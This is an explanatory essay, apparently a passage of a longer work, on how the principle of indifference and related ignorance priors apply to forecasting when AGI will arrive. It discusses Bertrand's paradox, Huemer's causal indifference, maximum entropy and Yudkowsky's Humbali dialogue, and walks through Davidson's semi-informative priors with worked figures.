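In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel argued that there are only two ways to defend the principle against Bertrand. The first, which he calls the distinction strategy, treats Bertrand's question as several questions, each with its own answer. The second, the well-posing strategy, which Jaynes pursued, treats it as a single question with one correct answer.

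The philosopher Louis Marinoff used the distinction strategy. He held that each way of drawing a random chord defines a different problem, and that the principle solves each without contradiction. *On the Principle of Indifference* treats the cube factory similarly, supposing that a dial in the factory sets the size of the next cube. If equal turns of the dial correspond to equal steps in length, the answer is 1/2, and if they correspond to equal steps in area, it is 1/4. The paper adds, against van Fraassen, that even after learning how the dial works, we still need the principle to conclude that the dial is equally likely to point in any direction.

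Shackel objects that someone who doesn't know which method was used is simply more ignorant, and the principle was meant to handle ignorance. We understand Bertrand's question even though he did not describe a method. The objection is convincing against the claim that the principle always gives an answer, but it does not affect the narrower claim that the principle works once we know about the dial.

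Extending indifference to the methods and averaging their answers doesn't solve the problem, because the average depends on how we count the methods. For the cube factory, the average of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 is 7/24, or 29%. Indifference over the cubes' weight gives 1/8, as volume does, and counting it as a fourth method lowers the average to 25%. Whether to count weight and volume as one method or two is another question about partitions. Shackel showed that the same problem arises for chords, where there are infinitely many possible methods and no natural measure over them.

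Shackel also rejected Jaynes's solution. Jaynes assumed that each chord is part of a long straight line that could cross other circles too. This is true of straws on a floor, but Bertrand asked about any random chord of a circle and did not mention such lines. Shackel therefore thought Jaynes had solved a special case. He conceded that he had not proved the well-posing strategy hopeless, only that nobody had given a good reason to expect it to succeed.

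### Indifference about causes

Huemer proposed choosing the partition by asking which facts explain the others. In one of his examples, somebody draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue or green marbles, and makes sure that a lamp is on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Indifference over the lamp's two states gives a 1/2 chance that it is on, while indifference over the marble's three possible colors gives 1/3. The second answer seems clearly better, and Huemer's explanation is that the marble determines the state of the lamp. We should spread our probabilities evenly over causes and calculate the probabilities of effects from them.

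Huemer applied the same idea to a car journey of fixed length, where the car's speed explains how long the journey takes. By this reasoning, we should be indifferent over the speed of AI research, which makes the chance of AGI within 20 years 2/3 in the earlier example. He also used the idea to defend Laplace's rule. An unknown constant chance of success explains the sequence of successes and failures, so we should put the uniform prior on that chance, not on the sequences.

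This is the most useful of the repairs for forecasting because it gives a reason to prefer one partition to another, but it requires some knowledge of causes. Suppose that the speed of research depends on its budget, and that doubling the speed takes four times as much money. Budgets explain speeds, so we should be indifferent over budgets. The lowest possible budget is 1/16 of the highest, and finishing within 20 years requires at least 1/4 of the highest. The chance of AGI within 20 years therefore rises from 2/3 to 4/5. Something also explains the budget, and being indifferent over that instead could change the probability again.

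Huemer anticipated this difficulty and suggested applying the principle at the deepest level of explanation we know about, then revising the probabilities if we discover a deeper level. Two forecasters who see the same record of failures could then reasonably disagree because one knows more about how research works.

He accepted that his rule does not settle every case. It is little help to Ada and Byron. Byron could argue that a constant yearly chance of an earthquake determines the chance for a decade, but a monthly chance determines the yearly one in the same way. In *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, Smithson wrote that it was not obvious how the rule would apply to the cube factory either. We would need to know whether the machinery sets the length of a side or measures out a quantity of iron.

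Smithson's main objection is that different partitions can exist at the same level of explanation. Laplace's rule assumes that the chance of success stays constant. Huemer argued that this assumption needs only a small initial probability, since a long unbroken run of one result would soon make it much more credible than the hypothesis that each result is independent of the others. Smithson replied with the hypothesis that the chance has been constant so far but drops to zero at the next trial, which fits every past result as well as a constant chance does. If both hypotheses start with the same probability, they remain equally probable however long the run lasts, and the chance that it continues never approaches certainty.

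Most people would reject a sudden drop to zero as contrived, but their judgment comes from expecting nature to be regular rather than from ignorance. In AI research, a changing chance of success isn't contrived, because the number of researchers and the power of their computers have grown enormously since 1956.

### Ranges of probability

If ignorance does not single out one probability, a forecaster could report a range. This approach, called imprecise probabilities, represents an opinion as a set of probability distributions. Ada and Byron could jointly say that the chance of another quiet decade is between 52% and 67%. That range may be enough for a decision. Both seismologists put the chance of an earthquake above 20%, so architects who would strengthen their buildings above that threshold do not need to know which seismologist is right.

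It is hard to decide which distributions belong in the set. The three answers for the cube factory run from 1/8 to 1/2, but we could also apply indifference to the square root of the length, or to its tenth power. If the set includes a distribution for every positive power, the answers cover everything between 0 and 1.

If the imaginary record in Laplace's rule holds *a* successes and *b* failures, instead of one of each, the chance of success after *N* failures is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *N*). When *a* and *b* can be any positive numbers, this chance can be anything between 0 and 1 for every *N*, so the range is as wide after seventy failures as after none.

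To learn from the record, a forecaster has to limit the set of priors. With one imaginary failure and between 0.1 and 1 imaginary successes, the chance of AGI in 2027 would be between 0.14% and 1.4%. This range is informative and shows how much the forecast depends on the prior. But ignorance alone can't justify the limits on the priors, which need support from evidence such as the success rate of other ambitious research.

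### Ignorance without probabilities

Norton draws a more radical conclusion. He separates the principle of indifference into two claims and accepts the first, that we should treat possibilities alike when we have no reason to distinguish them. But he thinks the paradoxes refute the second, that treating them alike means giving them equal probabilities.

He gives every possibility that is neither certain nor impossible the same value, *I*, instead of a probability. Redescribing the possibilities or dividing them more finely does not change this value. If we know nothing at all about when AGI will arrive, "by 2036" and "not by 2036" both have the value *I*. So does "by 2046", even though it covers ten more years than "by 2036". Probabilities cannot behave like this, because if "by 2036" and "by 2046" had the same probability, AGI would have no chance of arriving between those dates.

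Norton supports this with another example about light. With suitable units, wavelength multiplied by frequency equals 1. Someone who knows nothing about a wave might think its wavelength is more likely above 1 than below, because the range above 1 is infinite. But a wavelength above 1 means a frequency below 1, so the same argument applied to frequency gives the opposite result. Norton avoids the contradiction by giving both ranges equal support, and he does the same for any other way of dividing the scale.

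Giving "by 2046" no more support than "by 2036" may seem wrong. Norton describes an alternative that the philosopher Ben Eva developed, in which we can rank a possibility above its own parts but can't compare possibilities that exclude each other. "By 2046" then ranks above "by 2036", but we can't say whether AGI is more likely to arrive in the 2030s or the 2040s.

Both proposals represent complete ignorance more accurately than a uniform prior does, because they do not change when we redescribe the problem. But neither gives probabilities that can be added up, so neither can produce a timeline, a median date or the odds of a bet. Few forecasters would accept that limitation, and they have some reason not to, since none of them is completely ignorant about AI.

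### When equal probabilities are justified

Norton compares a pair of tossed coins with a pair on display. For fair, independent tosses, each of the four outcomes has a probability of 1/4. If the coins are in a collector's exhibit, the collector probably wants visitors to see both sides, so one head and one tail is by far the most likely arrangement. The two cases have the same possible outcomes and differ only in what we know about how the coins came to lie there. For the tossed coins, that knowledge includes a real symmetry between heads and tails.

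A shuffled deck has a symmetry of this kind too. Jaynes observed that if the chance of a poker hand depended on the order of the cards before the shuffle, we would say the deck had not been shuffled properly. Thorough shuffling makes the cards interchangeable, so we partition the possibilities into 52 equal cases, not into "the ace of spades" and "some other card". The baseball clubs are a rougher example. They play under the same rules, but some have better players, and anyone who knows which clubs those are should stop treating them all alike.

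Nothing comparable makes the years of AI research interchangeable. A forecaster who applies Laplace's rule to calendar years assumes that a year of work by a handful of researchers in the 1950s had the same chance of producing AGI as a year of work in 2026. This assumption is already a doubtful claim about how AI research works.

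## Whether admitting ignorance should push the date later

Admitting that a model might be wrong is not always a reason to forecast a later date for AGI. Forecasters who expect AGI soon are often told that this doubt should make them spread their probability more widely, and that a wider distribution has a later median. Nobody disputes that their model might be wrong, but neither step of the argument always holds.

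### Humbali and maximum entropy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, took up this argument in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue directed mainly against forecasts based on the brain's computing power. A character named Eliezer, who speaks for Yudkowsky, expects AGI well before 2050, the median he attributes to Open Philanthropy. An invented character, Humbali, tells him that the mere possibility of error should move him towards 2050. Eliezer's distribution has lower entropy because it puts more probability on each year before then, and Humbali argues that he should move towards maximum entropy to the extent that he might be wrong.

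Yudkowsky had met someone who thought that the less sure he was of his own forecast, the further he should move towards Open Philanthropy's. He made clear that Open Philanthropy itself had not argued this.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If the possible cases have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Entropy is zero when one case is certain. For a fixed number of cases, it is highest when all are equally likely. Four equally likely decades have an entropy of 2 bits, and eight have 3 bits.

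Eliezer replies by asking about a forecast with a median 50,000 years away. Someone could reach it from an ignorance prior by arguing that our species has gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI and will probably need about as long again. This is Gott's reasoning with the starting date moved from 1956 to the Stone Age. Humbali agrees that such a forecast is very unconfident, perhaps a little too much so. But it implies roughly a 99% chance of no AGI in the next 1,000 years (Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives 98%), and Humbali has to admit that anyone who stated that figure would sound overconfident.

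The forecast assigns a probability close to zero to the milestone arriving in any given period short enough for anyone to plan for, even though it seems humble because it hardly favours any one year over another.

Humbali then retreats to a distribution over the next century with a median 30 years away. He says that a later median would mean declaring that AGI probably won't arrive within 30 years, that an earlier one would mean declaring that it probably will, and that both seem overconfident. The same reasoning would justify a median 10 or 300 years away, since every median has half the probability on each side. Humbali's preferred date also changes during the dialogue. In the part set in 1988, he wants forecasts to centre on 2010, the date Yudkowsky attributes to the roboticist Hans Moravec.

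### Entropy needs a base measure

Under the principle of maximum entropy, a forecaster chooses the highest-entropy distribution that fits the known facts, because any other choice would add information the forecaster doesn't have. If the only known fact is that one of six cases is true, each case gets a probability of 1/6, as it would under the principle of indifference.

The formula for entropy given above treats all cases as equal in size. A forecaster who divides the future into years will therefore get a different answer from one who divides it into unequal periods. To make the choice explicit, we can give each case a weight *m*ᵢ, with the weights adding up to one, and write

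*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ)

The weights *m*ᵢ are called the base measure. This version of entropy reaches its maximum, zero, when every *p*ᵢ equals *m*ᵢ. Without further facts, the maximum-entropy distribution is therefore the base measure the forecaster put in.

Suppose AGI will arrive between 1 and 100 years from now. Maximising entropy over the number of years gives each year the same weight, and the median is 50.5 years. Maximising entropy over the logarithm of that number gives each doubling of the wait the same weight. The result is the log-uniform distribution, which has a median of 10 years, about four decades earlier.

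Humbali assumes equal weights for equal lengths of time, which cannot work over an endless future. If every year has the same positive probability, the total eventually exceeds one, and if every year has zero probability, the total is zero. There is also no maximum-entropy distribution to move towards, because a uniform distribution over *N* years has an entropy of log₂ *N*, which grows without limit. Choosing a last possible year solves these problems, but that choice then determines the forecast. With a limit of 10,000 years, the median is 5,000 years away and the chance of AGI in the next century is 1%.

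Maximum entropy over years can still give a definite median if the forecaster knows the average wait, but somebody ignorant of when AGI will arrive does not know that either. With a known average, the distribution is exponential, and its median is about 0.69 times the average. The median is therefore 21 years away if the average is 30 years, and 208 years away if the average is 300.

Years lack the symmetry that justifies equal weights for shuffled cards, because reversing the order of the years would change the problem. The year 2027 will begin with the chips, companies and AI systems that exist in December 2026, but nobody knows what 4027 will begin with. Earlier years also affect later ones, since AGI can't arrive for the first time in 2040 if it arrived in 2030.

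Jaynes, the main advocate of maximum entropy, did not present it as a complete method. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), he described it as one step towards removing the arbitrariness from priors. In *Ignorance priors and transformation groups* (2012), a chapter of his posthumously published textbook, he called the task of turning prior information into a unique prior the "as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

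### A wider distribution can have an earlier median

Even when everyone agrees on the base measure, higher entropy does not imply a later date. Suppose AGI will arrive in the 2030s, 2040s, 2050s or 2060s, and a forecaster gives these decades probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is 1.75 bits and the median is the end of the 2030s. A second forecaster assigns the same probabilities in reverse order, which gives the same entropy but a median at the end of the 2050s. If both become more ignorant and give each decade 1/4, the entropy rises to 2 bits and both medians move to the end of the 2040s, which is ten years later for the first forecaster and ten years earlier for the second.

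A distribution can also spread out without its median moving. A forecaster could keep half the probability before 2050 and spread the other half over the following century, then over a millennium, then over a million years. The entropy would rise each time while the median stayed at 2050.

A forecaster who doubts a model can give it part of the probability and the rest to a fallback prior, the distribution they would use without the model. Suppose that, under the model, AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 30 years from now. The table combines this forecast with each of the two distributions over 1 to 100 years described above.

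| Probability that the model is right | Median wait, falling back on equal weight per year | Median wait, falling back on the log-uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20.0 years | 20.0 years |
| 50% | 25.1 years | 17.6 years |
| 20% | 38.1 years | 14.1 years |
| 0% | 50.5 years | 10.0 years |

Doubt moves the date later in the middle column and earlier in the right-hand one. It still spreads out the forecasts in the right-hand column, even by Humbali's own measure, entropy. With equal weight per year, the model has an entropy of 4.3 bits and the log-uniform prior has 5.5, and any mixture of the two has higher entropy than the model alone.

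The median of a mixture of a model and a fallback prior always lies between their two medians. Doubting the model therefore moves the forecast towards the fallback's median, which may be earlier or later. At the end of 2026, Laplace's rule will have a median of 2097, so falling back on it will move a forecast later if the model's median is 2040 and earlier if it is 2150.

Humbali's argument is stronger against forecasts of the very near future, because AGI cannot arrive in the past. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive during 2027, which leaves almost no room for an earlier date. Nearly any fallback distribution has a later median, so doubt about that forecast should move it later.

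Even if admitting ignorance pushes the median date later, the median stays within the range of dates that the model allows as long as the forecaster gives the model more than a 50% chance of being right. One of the two participants in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* argues that AGI is not extremely likely to arrive within ten years. A forecaster could accept this, cut the probability of AGI within ten years from 95% to 60%, and still have a median less than ten years away.

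### Doubts about a particular model

A forecaster who finds a mistake should return to what they would have believed without it, and that may make them more certain. Someone who thinks they saw a dropped phone float upwards becomes less sure about gravity. When they learn it was a trick, they go back to predicting confidently that phones fall.

A forecaster may also have already included this doubt in the forecast. Eliezer tells Humbali that he has a range of dates on both sides of his median, and Humbali answers that this doesn't count, because Eliezer remains certain of the whole distribution. Humbali has a point, since a model's range covers only the uncertainties its builder included, and the builder may have left out some of the largest.

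Cotra's biological anchors report had this fault. Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research criticised it for being too certain, since it used single values for important inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Wider ranges for these inputs would have put more probability on early dates, the opposite of what Humbali would expect. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

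Cotra had cautiously adjusted that rate. She began with measurements showing that the computing power needed for an image-recognition task halved every 16 months, then assumed slower progress because she thought such narrow tasks might exaggerate it. Progress turned out to be much faster than the measurements had suggested. Her reasons for caution were sensible, but they addressed only one of the ways the measurements could be misleading.

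### The case for caution

Forecasters, including Yudkowsky, have a record of overconfidence. In 1999, aged nineteen, he wrote that 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to transcend humanity. By 2021 he was moving his dates a little later because events had tended to take longer than he guessed. This record is a better reason than Humbali's to push the date later, since it consists of observed errors in a known direction.

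The direction of the adjustment can change, though. Most people have underestimated the speed of AI progress since 2017, so someone correcting for those errors would move their dates earlier.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, argued for caution more generally in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). His median for transformative AI was around 2060, later than the model's. He and Cotra both tended to adjust toward later dates because they thought short timelines carried a burden of proof, even though Cotra saw reasons to think the model's dates were too late. Karnofsky expected that if he had talked with Moravec in 1990, he would also have chosen a later date than Moravec's. That would have improved on Moravec's forecast of 2010, but by 2026 Karnofsky's 2021 adjustment looked like a mistake.

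A burden of proof makes sense for an extraordinary claim with an ordinary alternative. It is harder to apply to a timeline, because a median of 2060 is itself a claim that there is an even chance nobody will build transformative AI for almost four decades. Karnofsky did not go as far as Humbali, and agreed that Cotra's report gave no reason for people to change their minds if they expected AGI soon on grounds unrelated to the brain.

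Other people's forecasts can supply such a reason. If several forecasters have evidence that you lack, the median of their forecasts reflects some of it, and you should move your estimate towards that median even if you don't know what the evidence is. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if they copied one another or settled on a date that sounded respectable. Humbali admits to adjusting his estimate towards those of the people he spends time with and looks up to.

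Yudkowsky suspected the same of the wider field. He cited Charles Platt's half-serious law that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, which fits a 2020 forecast of 2050. Karnofsky thought the law fit the record of past forecasts poorly, and noted that readers of Cotra's report had median estimates ranging from under 15 years away to his own 40.

Deferring to others can also mean moving the date earlier. The Metaculus forecasts of July 2026 were a reason for anyone who still expected AGI in the 2060s to do so.

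### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Some people go further than Humbali and treat uncertainty as a reason to expect nothing unusual. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander (2023) named this mistake of arguing from "we have no idea what will happen" to "therefore, it'll be fine". He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI, that every scenario is a distant possibility, and that society should go ahead. Alexander thought people had reasoned the same way about AI timelines for years, concluding that AGI must be far off because it is hard to predict.

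Humbali at least asks for a wider distribution, whereas the safe uncertainty fallacy puts almost all the probability on the world staying as it is.

Alexander imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. We could list a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill everyone, and conclude that the danger is 1%. This is another case of partition dependence, since listing more than two hundred would bring the estimate below 0.5%.

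He also recalled doctors who said early in the coronavirus outbreak that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, so there was no evidence against it either. The doctors assumed by default that the virus did not spread and treated the lack of studies as support for that assumption. Someone who rejects every model of AI progress as unproven, and then plans for decades without AGI, has chosen a default in the same way.

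Alexander's rule is that a person with no information about a statement should give it a 50% probability, and should make a specific case for any other number. The rule is useful against someone who claims total ignorance but gives AGI by 2036 a very low probability. It cannot produce a timeline, because it would assign "AGI by 2036" and "AGI by 2046" the same probability.

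## Adding reference classes and choosing the unit of effort

Davidson designed the semi-informative prior to correct Laplace's rule, which assigns too high a probability to early success. The prior keeps the rule's structure but lets the forecaster change the numbers that the rule fixes.

### The four inputs

The most important input is the first-trial probability, the chance that the first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2. The forecaster also chooses how many virtual successes, or imaginary successes, to add to the record; the more there are, the less each real failure changes the forecast. The start date determines when failures begin to count, and the trial definition determines what counts as one attempt.

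If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, then after *n* failed trials the chance that the next one succeeds is

1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1. *N* represents the initial doubt, based on how hard the task looked at the outset, and *n*/*v* represents the doubt that the failures have added.

Suppose a traveller arrives in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. If the traveller's prior has one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/2, the chance of rain the next day falls to 1/12. If the first-trial probability is 1/50 instead, the chance falls only to 1/60, because ten dry days don't surprise someone who already thought rain was rare.

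### Four reference classes

Davidson chose the first-trial probability for a year of AI research by looking at four reference classes, which are sets of past cases comparable to AGI in some respect.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
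| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter reading | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the reference class of ambitious technologies, Davidson listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out fields that failed, his cautious estimate is only a 25% chance of success in a field's first century, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. His optimistic estimate is a 50% chance in 50 years. His lower limit of 1/3000 corresponds to a 3% chance in a century, and he thought it unreasonable to go lower for a central aim of a well-funded field.

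The method can be tested by applying the same reasoning to every technology under development in 2020. If it predicts an implausible number of breakthroughs, it is flawed. Davidson supposed that there were ten such technologies and expected fewer than 0.5 of them to succeed within ten years, which means a yearly chance below 1/200 for each. The first-trial probability can be higher, because past failures have already lowered the yearly chance, and he set its upper limit at 1/100.

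To estimate how often technology transforms society, he assumed that it had happened twice and that the chance in any year was proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI can't be more likely than transformative technology in general, so the result, 1/130, is an upper limit. The weakness of this class is that perhaps no past technology has had an impact comparable to AGI's.

The mathematical conjectures have the best data. The research project AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in the next year of research. But there is little reason to think building AGI resembles proving a theorem.

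Davidson combined these figures informally and chose a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. No reference class sets a limit at 1/1000, so the lower end is a judgment. He called all the arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

Reviewers suggested other classes, including the time between a machine's conception and its construction, and ancient ambitions such as immortality. AGI belongs to all these classes, and each could give a different probability. This resembles the problem of dividing up the possible colours of a book, except that here people can check how long past projects took and argue about which ones resemble AGI. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) identified the choice of reference classes and the adjustments for other units of effort as the two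 most important parts of the framework.

### The central case

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success and trials counted in years from 1956, the 64 failures up to the end of 2020 reduce the chance of AGI in 2021 to 1/364. The chance of no AGI in the next sixteen years is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379, or 95.8%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 4.2%, about a fifth of the figure from Laplace's rule.

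These inputs also give a much more sensible forecast starting from 1956. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 3%, compared with 91% under Laplace's rule. The chance of the 64 years of failure that followed 1956 is 82%, compared with about 1.5% under Laplace's rule.

Each year of failure lowers the chance of AGI much less in this forecast than under Laplace's rule. If AGI has still not arrived at the end of 2026, the yearly chance will have fallen only from 1/364 to 1/370 in six years. Davidson concluded that decades of failure are not strong evidence against AGI arriving soon. Within his framework, someone who gives AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 must be relying mainly on a belief, held before the research began, that it would take centuries. But his own 4% also depends mainly on an assumption about how hard AGI would be before any research was done. A first-trial probability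 of 1/100 would raise it to 8.9%, and 1/1000 would lower it to 1.5%.

The other two inputs matter less. Davidson chose the number of virtual successes by asking how much past failures should lower the estimated chance of success. Suppose that chance starts at 1/100 per year and fifty years of failure follow. With 0.1 virtual successes, the estimate falls to 1/600, which seems too large a drop because fifty failures are unsurprising at those odds. With ten virtual successes, even a hundred failures lower it only to 1/110, which seems too small a change. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1. For a first-trial probability of 1/300, using 0.5 lowers the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

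Moving the start date to 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, raises the central forecast to 4.8%. We could also start in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have tried to automate their work since the beginning of society. Counting every year since then equally gives 0.2%, but this assumes that a year in the Bronze Age was as likely to produce AGI as a recent one. If we weight each year by its technological progress, all the years before 1956 amount to only 139 modern ones, and the forecast is 3.1%.

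### Counting researchers instead of years

The semi-informative prior fixes the simplest kind of partition dependence. If a forecaster first decides that AGI has, say, a 10% chance of arriving in the first 20 years, the first-trial probability is lower for a month than for a year. Using months gives more trials, but their lower probabilities offset this, so Ada and Byron would agree.

This does not help if one forecaster counts time and another counts researchers. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation with a trial defined as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. If that total grows at a constant percentage rate, every calendar year contains the same number of trials, and faster growth means more trials per year.

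He assumed that the reference classes reflect research that grows at an ordinary rate of 4.3% a year, the average growth of research in the United States from 1930 to 2014. At that rate, counting researchers gives the same forecast as counting years. But the number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year, so each year of AI research amounts to roughly two and a half ordinary years. The 64 years of failure become about 159 trials, and the sixteen years to 2036 become about 40:

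1 − (299 + 159)/(299 + 159 + 40) = 8%

There are two and a half times as many trials, but the forecast only roughly doubles because faster growth also adds to the number of past failures. Estimates of the growth of AI research ranged from 3% to 21% a year, which gives forecasts of 3% to 11%.

Davidson counted percentage increases in researcher-years as trials, rather than individual researcher-years. If each researcher-year were a trial, exponential growth in the number of researchers would concentrate most of the probability of AGI in a period of about twenty years. The yearly chance of AGI would also stay just as high after a thousand years of failure, as it does when a forecaster counts observers in a growing field.

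He also derived the percentage rule from a standard economic model of research. If *A* is the level of technology and *L* the number of researchers, the model is

d*A*/d*t* = δ*LA*^φ

where δ is a constant and φ describes whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. Dividing by *A*^φ and integrating shows that, when φ is less than 1, *A* is proportional to *R*^(1/(1 − φ)), where *R* is the total research so far. Each 1% increase in *R* then raises *A* by a fixed percentage. If φ is 0.5, for example, 1% more research raises the level of technology by about 2%. The final step is to assume that every 1% improvement in technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

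The number of researchers rose exponentially during the twentieth century while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate, which supports φ being less than 1. The final assumption has much less support. Together the assumptions form a small theory of how research works, so a forecaster who counts researchers in this way has already begun to rely on a mechanism.

### Counting compute

In the third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power, or compute, that anyone has used to develop an AI system. Davidson expected the price of compute to fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036. The compute for GPT-3, the largest system of 2020, cost about $4.6 million, and he considered two possible spending levels for 2036.

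He also tried four ways of finding a first-trial probability for compute. The first converted the figure for researchers, using an estimate that one doubling of research is worth about five doublings of compute. The second assumed an even chance of AGI by the time a system uses as much computation as a human brain performs in its first 30 years, about 10²⁴ operations. The third assumed an even chance by the time a system uses as much as evolution did, about 10⁴¹ operations, and ignored failures below the 10²¹ needed to run a human brain for two weeks. The fourth spread the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹.

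| Method | AGI by 2036 if the largest system costs $100 million | AGI by 2036 if it costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion from research | 7% | 13% |
| A human lifetime | 9% | 16% |
| Evolution | 13% | 22% |
| Equal chance for each order of magnitude | 15% | 28% |
| Average | 11% | 20% |

Averaging over the methods and levels of spending gives about 15%. The lower level of spending proved far too cautious, since OpenAI had spent more than $100 million on GPT-4 by 2023.

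The next table shows Davidson's results for all three units. The first three columns of figures use low, central and high first-trial probabilities, and the last combines a high probability with a late start date.

| Unit of effort | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-year | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

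The central estimate almost quadruples from the top row to the bottom, mainly because research and compute were growing quickly, so the years up to 2036 contain many trials. The start date also contributes, because half the weight in the central compute estimate is on methods that ignore most of the early failures.

This is partition dependence, but it also involves real information. A forecaster who counts only years ignores that AI research has grown faster than most research. Huemer's advice to be indifferent over causes favours counting researchers or compute, since the passing of a year does not produce AGI by itself. Choosing between the two is harder because it requires a view about which drives AI progress.

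### Equal chances for each order of magnitude

The highest forecasts in the compute version come from giving each order of magnitude the same probability. Davidson began with twenty orders of magnitude, from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ operations. He set aside 20% for the possibility that AGI needs more than evolution did, which left 4% for each order. By 2020, GPT-3 had ruled out 2.7 orders, and redistributing their probability raised each remaining order to about 4.5%. By 2036, developers would cover another 3.3 orders at the lower level of spending, giving a 15% probability of AGI, or 6.3 orders at the higher level, giving 28%.

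A simpler case shows how strongly such a forecast depends on growth. Suppose AGI needs at most ten more orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If each order of magnitude is equally likely to be the one that suffices, each has a 10% probability. If effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 each year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude, the probability that AGI has arrived rises by 5.6 percentage points a year.

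| Yearly growth of effective compute | Percentage points added per year | Median wait | Median wait with indifference over raw operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.5 | 34 years | 66 years |
| 3.6 times | 5.6 | 9 years | 17 years |
| 10.7 times | 10 | 5 years | 9 years |

The last column gives equal probability to equal numbers of operations. Because the tenth order of magnitude contains 90% of the operations in the range, it gets 90% of the probability. With growth of 3.6 times a year, the chance of AGI within nine years is about 1 in 100,000, compared with an even chance when each order of magnitude gets equal probability.

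In this case there is a good reason to prefer orders of magnitude. Someone who doesn't know whether AGI needs a thousand times more effective compute or a billion times more shouldn't be 90% sure that the requirement lies in the last tenfold increase. Giving each order of magnitude an equal chance is still a substantive assumption, though. If the upper limit comes from evolution, for instance, a search with only a tiny fraction of evolution's computation might have almost no chance of finding anything. The early orders of magnitude should then get less probability than the later ones.

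The forecast also depends on the upper limit. Raising it from ten orders of magnitude to twenty halves every yearly probability and doubles every wait to the median. The limit has to come from an estimate of how much effort would be enough, which an ignorance prior can't provide.

If the limit is right, each year without AGI raises the chance of AGI in the next year, whereas under Laplace's rule it lowers that chance. With growth of 3.6 times a year, the chance of AGI in the first year is 5.6%. After nine years without AGI, only half the range remains, and the chance for the next year is 11%. The framework with virtual successes can't represent this, because its long tail always leaves room for AGI to be much harder than expected.

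Growth may also slow. Suppose effective compute grows 10.7 times a year for five years and 1.4 times a year after that. The first five years cover just over half the range and give a 51% chance of AGI. After that, each year adds only 1.5 percentage points. A forecaster with these beliefs would think AGI will probably arrive within about five years but could otherwise take decades.

### Combining the versions

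In the central estimate, Davidson gives each of the three units an initial weight of 30% and assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start date | 1956 | 85% on 1956, 15% on a late start | 20% on 1956, 80% on a late start |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
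| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Weighting 4%, 8% and 15% at 30% each gives about 8%. The full calculation also gives less weight to versions that made AGI by 2020 more likely, and it assumes the largest system of 2036 will cost $1 billion. The result is 7.5%, which he rounded to 8%. According to Epoch AI, the combined forecast does not reach a 10% chance of AGI until about 2044.

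Giving the three units equal weight also relies on indifference, and the result depends on how we group the units. If we first divided the weight equally between time and research inputs, then split the second half equally between researchers and compute, calendar years would get half the total. The average of the three central estimates would fall from 9% to just under 8%, a small change compared with the effect of the first-trial probability.

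Davidson obtained the low and high estimates by making several cautious choices at once, or several bold ones, within a framework that leaves out most of the evidence about AI. So the estimates also do not mark the limits of reasonable opinion about AGI.

### Can AI research be a series of equal trials?

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* accepted the general idea of repeated attempts but called the framework "useless". The commenter doubted that a "first trial" is a clear enough event to have a sensible probability, and saw no reason to base estimates for every later trial on its chance of success.

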